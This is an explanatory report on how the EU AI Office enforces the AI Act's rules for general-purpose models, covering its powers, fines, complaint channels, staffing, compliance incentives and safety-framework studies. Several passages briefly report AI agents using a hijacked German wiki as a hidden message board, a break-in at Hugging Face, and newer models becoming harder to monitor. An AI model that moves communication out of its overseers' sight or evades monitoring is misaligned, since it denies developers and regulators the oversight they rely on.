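According to the law firm Orrick (2024), Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive jurisdiction to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, which it exercises through the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the Commission to act (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*), but it cannot itself fine the provider.

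The Office has had four formal powers since 2 August 2026, but it usually tries an informal conversation before using them. The table is based on the European Commission's pages on Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101.

| Step | What the AI Office can do | Penalty if the provider refuses | What users notice if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | Ask questions and discuss solutions | None, but a formal step may follow | Nothing |
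| Request for information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | Fine | Nothing at first |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, if necessary with its source code | Fine | Nothing at first, but nobody outside the company has checked the risk |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Fine | The model may stay on sale despite the Office's concerns |
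| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Forced collection | Nothing, unless the provider raises its prices or leaves the market |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

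### From informal questions to a recall

The American developer in the earlier example puts its 400-billion-parameter model on sale on 1 September 2027. Suppose that in October a security firm shows the AI Office an easy way around the filter that blocks requests for attack code.

The Office would probably start by calling the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their summer 2026 incidents before making them public, and an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", according to Euronext. At this stage the developer can send its test results or decline to discuss them, and customers use the model as before. The Act also lets the Office hold a "structured dialogue" before each of the first three formal steps, but does not require it.

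If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Office can request the developer's Model Report, its records of filter tests and anything else the Office needs to assess compliance. The Office must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer's lawyers or its EU representative can reply, but the developer remains responsible for its lawyers' mistakes.

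A developer can be fined for refusing a request even if its model is safe, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks the fine if it ignores that one too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. An uncooperative developer could gain some time this way, during which its customers would be using a model with a known flaw in its filter.

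The Office can then evaluate the model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it requested was not enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, so in this example it would not have to wait for the developer's answers.

The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Office ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Office can specify how fast the model must respond during tests and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' activity. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months,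 and the developer can object to an expert who lacks independence or the right skills. The Office's access is much deeper than what independent researchers get under the Code of Practice.

A developer that refuses to give the AI Office access to a model risks a fine, but the refusal doesn't take the model off the market. Customers would keep using it without knowing how serious any flaw was.

If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it, for example by repairing the filter. The developer may instead offer its own solution, such as selling the model's coding functions only to vetted security firms until the filter works. The Commission can make such a commitment binding and close the matter. Both sides have reasons to prefer this, because the developer helps choose the remedy and the Commission avoids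 a long dispute over whether there was a breach.

The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If the terms mean much the same for models, withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also takes the model away from existing customers. The two differ little for a model offered through an API, because existing customers still need the developer's computers to answer every request. A restriction could be narrower. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that it could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU, and advises companies to build their products so that they can switch models by changing a setting.

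Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and authorised representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To correct a breach of those duties, the Commission has to rely on an evaluation that finds a serious risk, on its power to restrict the model, or on the threat of a fine. If a provider's only breach were reporting an incident late, the Commission could fine it but might have no suitable way to make it report faster in future.

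The provider has to carry out any of these measures itself. Articles 88 to 94 don't let the Office switch off an API in California, and the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. If the provider refused, European customers would keep access to a model that the Office considered dangerous, without knowing how long they would have it. A provider with a large European business would be more likely to comply or go to court than to refuse.

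The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and a first examination points to a breach. Such an order can keep a model off the market. This is the closest the EU's rules come to blocking a launch, although developers still need no advance approval. The Act's articles on model providers do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission had no authority to create them in an implementing regulation.

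### Fines and the provider's defence

The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act's rules for models, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, denies access for an evaluation, or does not take a measure the Commission has requested. It must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's turnover, whichever is higher, and the two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, though the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also take into account commitments that a provider made in a code of practice, which explains why signatories expected smaller fines.

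The provider has procedural rights at each stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces Article 94 of the AI Act, which gives model providers the safeguards in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the company at least ten working days to comment first.

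Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask for more time. It can also see the evidence against it, with other companies' business secrets removed. Fuller versions go only to outside lawyers and experts named by the provider, who must not show them to the provider.

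The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each formal step in the investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

The implementing regulation sets no deadline that would speed up a case, so a fine could easily come after people have stopped buying the model it concerns. The fine might still change how the company treats its next model, but only the steps before a fine can protect people while they are using the model.

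### Complaints, whistleblowers and expert alerts

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative and can monitor whether signatories follow an approved code of practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*. It also depends on outsiders to report problems. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers one reporting route, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares it with two others.

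| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |
| General complaints tool | Individuals and organisations | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |

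The Milan company from the earlier example could use the first channel if its supplier refused to explain the model's limitations. It would sign a form, say which rules the supplier had broken, and email this to the Office with any evidence. If the complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the company before closing them without deciding on a fine.

The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a provider under investigation can see the file as part of its defence, as PPC Land points out, and could learn who complained. The Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after the case closes. A small firm that depends on one model may decide that a missing document is not worth a dispute with the model's provider.

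An engineer at a model provider can report a violation at less risk through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which has a secure inbox where the Office can ask further questions without learning the engineer's name. Employees may be the only people who know that a company left a bad test result out of its Model Report.

None of the channels suits a photographer who suspects that a developer trained a model on her pictures. She has not built a product on the model and does not work for the developer. The general tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the copyright duties. She can write to the developer's copyright contact, if it has one, but the Act gives her no right to a formal complaint like the Milan company's.

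The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do this when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use any of its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. If the panel needs information from a provider for its own work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

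### What the Office has done since August 2026

The first formal requests, dated 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that, under the requests, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions.

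Much of this first round was therefore about missing paperwork. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been talking closely with some of them. In mid-September the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Cornelißen, although their incidents had caused most of the public alarm. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* describes the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

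On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about a German-language wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to Cornelißen. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the company would do next. He would not say when OpenAI had filed its report. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its duty to report without undue delay. Its managers had known about the matter for weeks before confirming it publicly on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that the Commission had announced no enforcement step in response.

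Regnier was more forceful on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents. He said providers should "get their house in order" and that, in extreme cases, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

By 14 October the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's similar incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this an investigation, but the Commission has not announced proceedings that could lead to a fine.

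In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, Maximilian Henning reported in the news outlet Rapporteur. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem that extends beyond the summer's incidents to models now on sale.

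By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, restrictions or fines under these rules. No European customer is known to have lost access to a model because of them. ENISA has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not under Article 92. In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

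### How many people do the work

The AI Office unit that evaluates models probably has about 40 staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36 in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report of about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September. These are probably the same unit, and rounding or a few new recruits would explain the difference. Agence Europe's figure of 40 out of 140 staff in the whole Office probably refers to this unit too.

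McNeil (2026) reported on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people", a third number that is harder to interpret. If all 38 had joined a safety unit of 36, the unit would have had 74 people by September, nearly twice the number in the New York Times. Either most of them went to other units, or 38 is another count of the safety unit itself, which the article's headline calls a "new team".

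Budget figures for enforcement are hard to find. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times concluded that limited money and staff had hampered enforcement, and that the necessary technical knowledge was still being developed. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the Commission can keep a list of outside experts and appoint them without a new selection procedure each time. These measures could help with a single evaluation, but a unit of about 40 people would struggle to examine several developers' models in depth at once, especially as each developer may release a new model before the Office has finished examining the last one.

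### The dispute over slow enforcement

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a party ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said on a Politico podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. He argued that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology.

In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, went further in an open letter to EU leaders, written with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers tell it, for example about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on providers'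 own declarations.

The Commission maintains that enforcement is under way. "The AI Act is fully enforced," Regnier said in September. In October, after Voss's remarks, Virkkunen said that the Office had "started enforcing these rules" and was ready to take all necessary steps. Both statements came before the open letter. The further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in the same month as the letter.

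Some of the delay follows from the law. The Office can test a model to check its provider's compliance only after it finds that the information it requested is insufficient. By December, it had held its powers for only four months. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened during testing, which the Act may not cover, so a hasty decision could fail in court.

That defence does not explain why the Office has not started an evaluation. The Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model on the market to investigate its risks without first requesting information or settling whether the Act covered the July break-in. Reports that new models are harder to monitor would be a plausible reason to start. The Office may be saving its few specialists for a clearer case, or may still expect the companies to cooperate, but the Commission has not given either explanation.

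The letter's demand for verification may matter more than its demand for speed. Information requests mostly produce more statements from the companies, which 40 people can read faster than they can check. If OpenAI and Anthropic answer the November questions by describing new safeguards, the Office will have to decide whether to accept the descriptions or test the safeguards itself.

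## Why foreign developers comply and what it has changed in safety

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines under the rules for general-purpose models, yet most of the leading American developers had signed the Code of Practice. The usual explanation is that these companies want to keep selling in Europe and find it cheaper to follow the same practices everywhere than to maintain separate ones for Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism the Brussels effect in 2012.

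The effect takes two forms. Companies may follow EU rules in countries that do not require them to (a *de facto* effect), or other legislatures may adopt rules influenced by the EU's (a *de jure* effect). An American company that follows EU rules only for its European customers is obeying the law, so its compliance is not evidence of either form.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects EU rules to spread when the EU market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, buyers cannot move elsewhere, and the product is costly to split by region. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) refined these conditions and applied them to the Commission's first draft of the Act. Frontier models meet some of the conditions much better than others.

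The EU market is large enough that few companies with a European business would give it up lightly. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, and two of their methods gave 20% to 22%. But if the EU accounts for 15% of a developer's sales, a change made to the model worldwide also affects the other 85%, so the developer has to consider how the change affects customers elsewhere.

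It also helps that a few large multinationals dominate the market, because they can absorb fixed costs and tend to choose the same strategy. Google and Facebook applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide, which is an encouraging precedent for another voluntary code.

Regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows large fines, and national regulators had issued 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021. But many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred there were unresolved. The AI Act avoids this problem by giving the AI Office sole authority over model providers, but an understaffed Office could cause similar delays.

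EU rules can change behaviour abroad only where they are stricter than local ones. In 2022 hardly any other jurisdiction had rules for these models. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, which narrows the gap, though the EU is still stricter on copyright.

EU consumers will not move abroad to get a better chatbot, but a multinational bank could have its New York office use a model that is unavailable in Frankfurt, which is far easier than moving a factory. Buyers can also switch to a rival's model. This makes them less captive than Bradford's theory assumes, but it also makes leaving the EU market more expensive for any one developer, because competitors would take its customers.

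The last condition, the cost of splitting the product, depends on the duty. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes that a company must make early in development from those it can add at the end. Tesla, for example, limited its Autopilot in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. For a frontier model, the main duties and commitments divide as follows:

| EU duty or commitment | Can the developer confine it to Europe? |
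|---|---|
| Respecting copyright opt-outs in training | Only by training a second model |
| Testing the model for dangerous abilities | Not if it sells the same model elsewhere |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Not if it uses the same weights elsewhere |
| Filtering dangerous requests | Yes, by the user's location |
| Publishing a training summary | No, anyone can read it online |
| Sending documents and incident reports to the AI Office | Yes |

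A user in Texas benefits from some EU rules whatever the developer decides, but could still get a weaker filter than a user in Spain. The GDPR also spread unevenly. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to have their data erased and to transfer it.

### The 2022 forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. They were most confident that there would be a de facto effect for high-risk products such as medical devices. They thought one was also likely in some cases for general-purpose models, depending on whether legislators extended the Act to them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training.

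Legislators did extend the Act to general-purpose models, and the copyright duty does affect pre-training. The forecast for high-risk products cannot be tested yet because those rules now start in December 2027 at the earliest. Siegmann and Anderljung also warned that the EU's leverage could have a downside, because suppliers might launch in other markets first.

They thought US states were much more likely than the federal government to copy the EU, and named California as the most notable candidate. They also doubted there would be a de facto effect in China, because the main Chinese technology companies mostly sold at home or already made separate products for export. That reasoning is weaker now that Chinese developers release open models that people download worldwide. Even so, no Chinese developer has signed the Code.

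Bradford saw her theory at work in 2025. In a New York Times article summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, she argued that President Trump could not protect American companies from foreign rules, and that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft saw the Code as a chance to build trust and streamline their policies worldwide. Signing shows that a company expects to gain from compliance, but not whether it has changed how it handles a model's dangers, in Europe or elsewhere.

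### A developer's decision

A developer can comply everywhere, make a separate EU version, delay its European launch or stay out. It can also sell in Europe without complying and risk a fine.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and makes a yearly profit of €1.2 billion in the EU before compliance costs. Complying costs €50 million a year, and launching three months late loses €300 million. If the developer ignores the rules, it has a 10% chance of the maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million. The expected cost of the fine is therefore €60 million. All these numbers are invented except the 3%.

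| Choice | Calculation (€ million) | EU profit in the first year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere, on time | 1,200 − 50 | 1,150, minus any profit lost outside the EU |
| Make an EU version | 1,200 − 50 | 1,150, minus the cost of the second version |
| Comply, but launch three months late | 1,200 − 300 − 50 | 850 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Sell without complying | 1,200 − (10% × 600) | 1,140 on average |

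Staying out of Europe is by far the worst choice. Compliance would have to cost 24 times as much before the developer did better by leaving, so a threat to leave over compliance costs would not be very credible.

The developer sells one model everywhere if the profit it would lose outside Europe by selling the compliant model there is less than the cost of making and maintaining a second version. A second training run for the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take about 20 million chip-hours. At an invented price of €2 per chip-hour, that is €40 million before staff and testing. If leaving out European newspapers' articles cost the developer only €10 million in sales elsewhere, it would respect the opt-outs worldwide. A filter that applies only in Europe might cost €1 million, so the developer would make a separate version even if using the filter everywhere would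 lose it only a small number of customers.

A three-month delay would cost the developer €300 million if it lost a whole quarter's European profit, far more than the €50 million compliance bill or the €60 million expected fine. But if most customers kept paying for its older model while they waited, the loss might be only €30 million, and a delay that avoided the risk of a fine could be worthwhile.

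Complying and ignoring the rules are the two closest options, differing by only €10 million. The developer breaks even when the chance of the maximum fine is 50 ÷ 600, or about 8.3%. Below that, ignoring the rules pays better. A 10% chance of the maximum fine is a high estimate for a regulator that has yet to impose any fine. However, a 10% chance of also losing the European market for three months would add €30 million to the expected cost of non-compliance, and business customers may refuse to buy from a provider in trouble with the regulator.

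A smaller risk of a fine is enough to make compliance worthwhile if the developer would do most of the work anyway. Suppose €40 million of the €50 million pays for tests and security that the developer already wants. The EU rules then add only €10 million in costs, and a 1.7% chance of the maximum fine is enough to justify complying. Weak enforcement can therefore produce wide compliance, but mainly with the rules that change a company's behaviour least.

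### An open-weight developer with no European revenue

A small developer in Seoul that gives away its model's weights and earns nothing in Europe would lose €100,000 there if compliance cost that much, and nothing if it excluded European users. Any compliance cost therefore gives it a financial reason to exclude them.

The developer may still benefit from including Europe, where programmers might find bugs or build tools for the model and some users could later become paying customers. If these benefits are worth more than €100,000, it should comply. The Act's exemption for open-source models makes compliance more likely by lowering its cost.

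The developer could also publish the model worldwide and ignore the Act. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, so a 10% chance of that fine would have an expected cost of €1.5 million. If the AI Office has no one in Europe to contact and no assets to seize, the chance might be nearer 0.1%, which would reduce the expected cost to €15,000.

Few developers on Hugging Face seem to think much about the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) examined more than five million records from the platform, including model descriptions, discussions and file changes, and found that just over 1,500, or about 0.03%, explicitly mentioned the Act. Some developers claimed to comply, some assigned responsibility to whoever used the model, and some said the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose. Much of what is on Hugging Face is datasets, small models and demonstrations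 with no duties under Chapter V, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act, so the low figure does not mean that nearly everyone else is breaking the law.

### Safety frameworks before and after the Code

The large developers had safety frameworks before the Code required them. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, when experts were also drafting the Code. Their timing therefore does not show how much the summit influenced them and how much the coming EU rules did.

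*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the group would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was not due to gaps in scientific knowledge.

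Some of the lowest scores were for arrangements that the Code now expects. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. If companies add these arrangements in later frameworks, it would be reasonable to credit the Code. Stelling and colleagues provide a baseline for that comparison but do not make it. They scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does.

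*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set one danger threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020 to 2024 rates. It later dropped the number and compared progress with "historical rates", while telling readers that it had sharpened its capability levels.

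A reader relying on a company's own account of its revisions would have missed much of this. On Zhu's strict test, the companies did not properly identify 64% of material changes, including new commitments. On a looser test, which gives credit for naming the general kind of commitment that changed, the figure was 30%. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

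Zhu compared revisions made before and after 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect. The share of poorly identified changes rose from 60% to 67%, while the share of weakened commitments fell from 78% to 72%. There were only three revisions before that date and five after, so neither difference is strong evidence about the law's effect. The comparison also can't test the effect of the EU's Code, because the cutoff date is five months too late.

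His counts allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta, which refused. The table covers the revisions that American companies made in 2026.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | 6 | 10 | 11 |
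| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Yes | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 11 | 13 | 57 |

By this count, the Code's signatories other than Google DeepMind look worse than Meta. They should look better if signing had made companies' public promises stronger. But the count gives trivial and vital promises equal weight, and a company with a detailed framework has more to weaken.

Public frameworks may also be a poor guide to what signatories promise the AI Office. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found that the company had moved its security-audit commitments there without notifying readers of its main framework. One promise in the new document follows the wording of California's law almost exactly, so American law seems to have shaped at least part of the document.

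Zhu's figures need some caution because a language model did much of the initial coding and no second person coded the changes independently. The general direction held up in checks with other runs and models, but the exact percentages depend on how readers judge a partly announced change.

### Published information and outside testing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall occurred because the researchers made the index stricter, kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

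Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. The Code probably did not cause the difference, because Wan and colleagues assessed flagship models as of May 2025, two months before it was published. It is more likely that companies already inclined to disclose information were more willing to sign. There were also exceptions to the pattern. Mistral, a signatory, was in the bottom group, which averaged 15, while Meta, which did not sign, was in the middle group, which averaged 36.

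The evidence on outside testing is even thinner. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate a model before release, and that most gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests. Zhu found that OpenAI reduced an early commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to an optional clause about outside evaluation in the next version. OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this. Neither study measures how much outside testing companies allowed before and after July 2025, a comparison needed to judge the Code's main addition.

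### What the Act caused

The Act's effect is clearest in practices that are new to companies. Before the Act, no developer published a training summary on the Commission's template, and now there are dozens. EU regulators also received no unredacted safety frameworks, reports on new models or formal notices of serious incidents before the Act. It is hard to see what else would have caused these changes.

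Safety frameworks, danger thresholds and tests before release were already industry practice. The Code made them more specific and gave the AI Office grounds to ask about them. That has some value even if a company's tests stay the same, because a developer could drop a voluntary promise at any time, but under the Act it would still have to show that it was managing the risk.

The Code may have done more than the before-and-after figures suggest. The Act passed in 2024 and companies helped draft the Code, so some may have improved their practices before July 2025. Competition between developers has also intensified since then, and standards might have fallen further without EU rules. Both are plausible, but neither is evidence of an improvement. On present evidence, the Act has made existing safety work more visible to a regulator, with little sign that it has made that work much more demanding.

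### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also requires large developers to have a safety framework. The table draws on work by Stelling and colleagues, work by Zhu, and Arnold and Llerena's comparison of incident rules.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU's Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
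| After a material change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Send the AI Office the update, with a changelog, within five business days |
| Models used only inside the company | Expressly covered | Disputed |
| Reportable incidents | Mostly those that cause actual harm | Also serious security breaches in which nobody is hurt |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

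Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed, so a developer can meet both with a general explanation. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but did not publish one for its largest revision.

Much of the similarity between the two laws may come from existing company practice, which both California and the EU turned into a legal duty, so the resemblance does not prove that California copied the EU. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of such frameworks as best practice.

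New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of a reportable incident as the other state laws, rather than the Code's, which suggests that the states borrowed it from one another.

In a 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Siegmann and Anderljung had described this route in 2022. A company that already follows EU rules asks other lawmakers to accept or adopt them, because following a second set would cost it more. They found only one EU law that had clearly spread this way, an environmental management scheme.

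The Act has had a mixed reception outside the United States. *Risk without borders*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, reports that India sees the Act as a source of inspiration, while some South African civil society groups warn against following European rules uncritically. The institute doubts that the Act can serve as a global model. It examined nine malicious uses of AI and judged that the Act covers only one, state surveillance, extensively. European legislators left much of the rest to other EU laws, which a foreign government would be unlikely to adopt along with the Act.

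This is a fair warning to a country that wants to copy the Act alone, but the institute's assessment is too harsh on the rules for models. The institute describes the danger of biological weapons as almost unregulated, although the Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess it. Its criticism that the Act omitted sexual deepfakes and child abuse material is also out of date, because the 2026 amendment banned both.

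### Pressure from Washington

The US government can make enforcement expensive for the EU. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. President Trump responded by announcing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and said he was considering a tariff (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). Section 301 lets the US act against foreign practices it considers unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

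American lawmakers had asked that same week for a trade investigation covering both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump has also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

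These disputes were about other digital laws and taxes, not the AI Act's rules for models. They are also separate from the tariffs reported in Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) based those tariffs on excess manufacturing capacity.

Still, a Commission official considering a fine for OpenAI or Google now has to take into account that tariffs would hurt European carmakers, wine producers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Those exporters would have good reason to ask their governments for leniency. This could weaken compliance even if the law stayed the same. In the earlier example, if the developer believed that tariff threats had cut the chance of the maximum fine from 10% to 5%, the expected fine would fall to €30 million. That is less than the €50 million cost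 of compliance, so ignoring the rules would become more profitable than complying.

There is no clear sign so far that the threats have worked. The Commission fined Google despite years of American complaints about such penalties, and in 2025 Virkkunen reportedly called the EU's digital rules non-negotiable in trade talks. The lack of fines under the AI Act may be because the AI Office's powers are so new.

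The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections may reduce the pressure. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI and hopes that a weaker Trump will make one easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss the subject with Congress, though she expects it to take time. If Congress passed similar safety rules, American developers would have to do much of the same work at home. Complying in Europe would then require less extra work, and the EU would depend less on the threat of a fine.

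## Products that reach Europe late or not at all

A developer that finds Europe's rules too costly can release a product there late, leave out part of it, or not release it there at all. Companies have done all three since 2023. They have mostly held back assistants and features, but they usually release the models on time. Data protection and competition law account for more of the delays than the AI Act does.

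### How often models arrive late

The most systematic count comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each delay. Their 68 cases probably count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main legal barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than text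 models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

These attributions need some caution because public explanations for a delay come largely from the product's maker, which chooses what to disclose. The count also weights minor models and flagships equally. Delays have been rarer for the very best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The EU waited once, when Claude 3 Opus came to Anthropic's website 71 days late in 2024, though developers could use it through the API from the first day.

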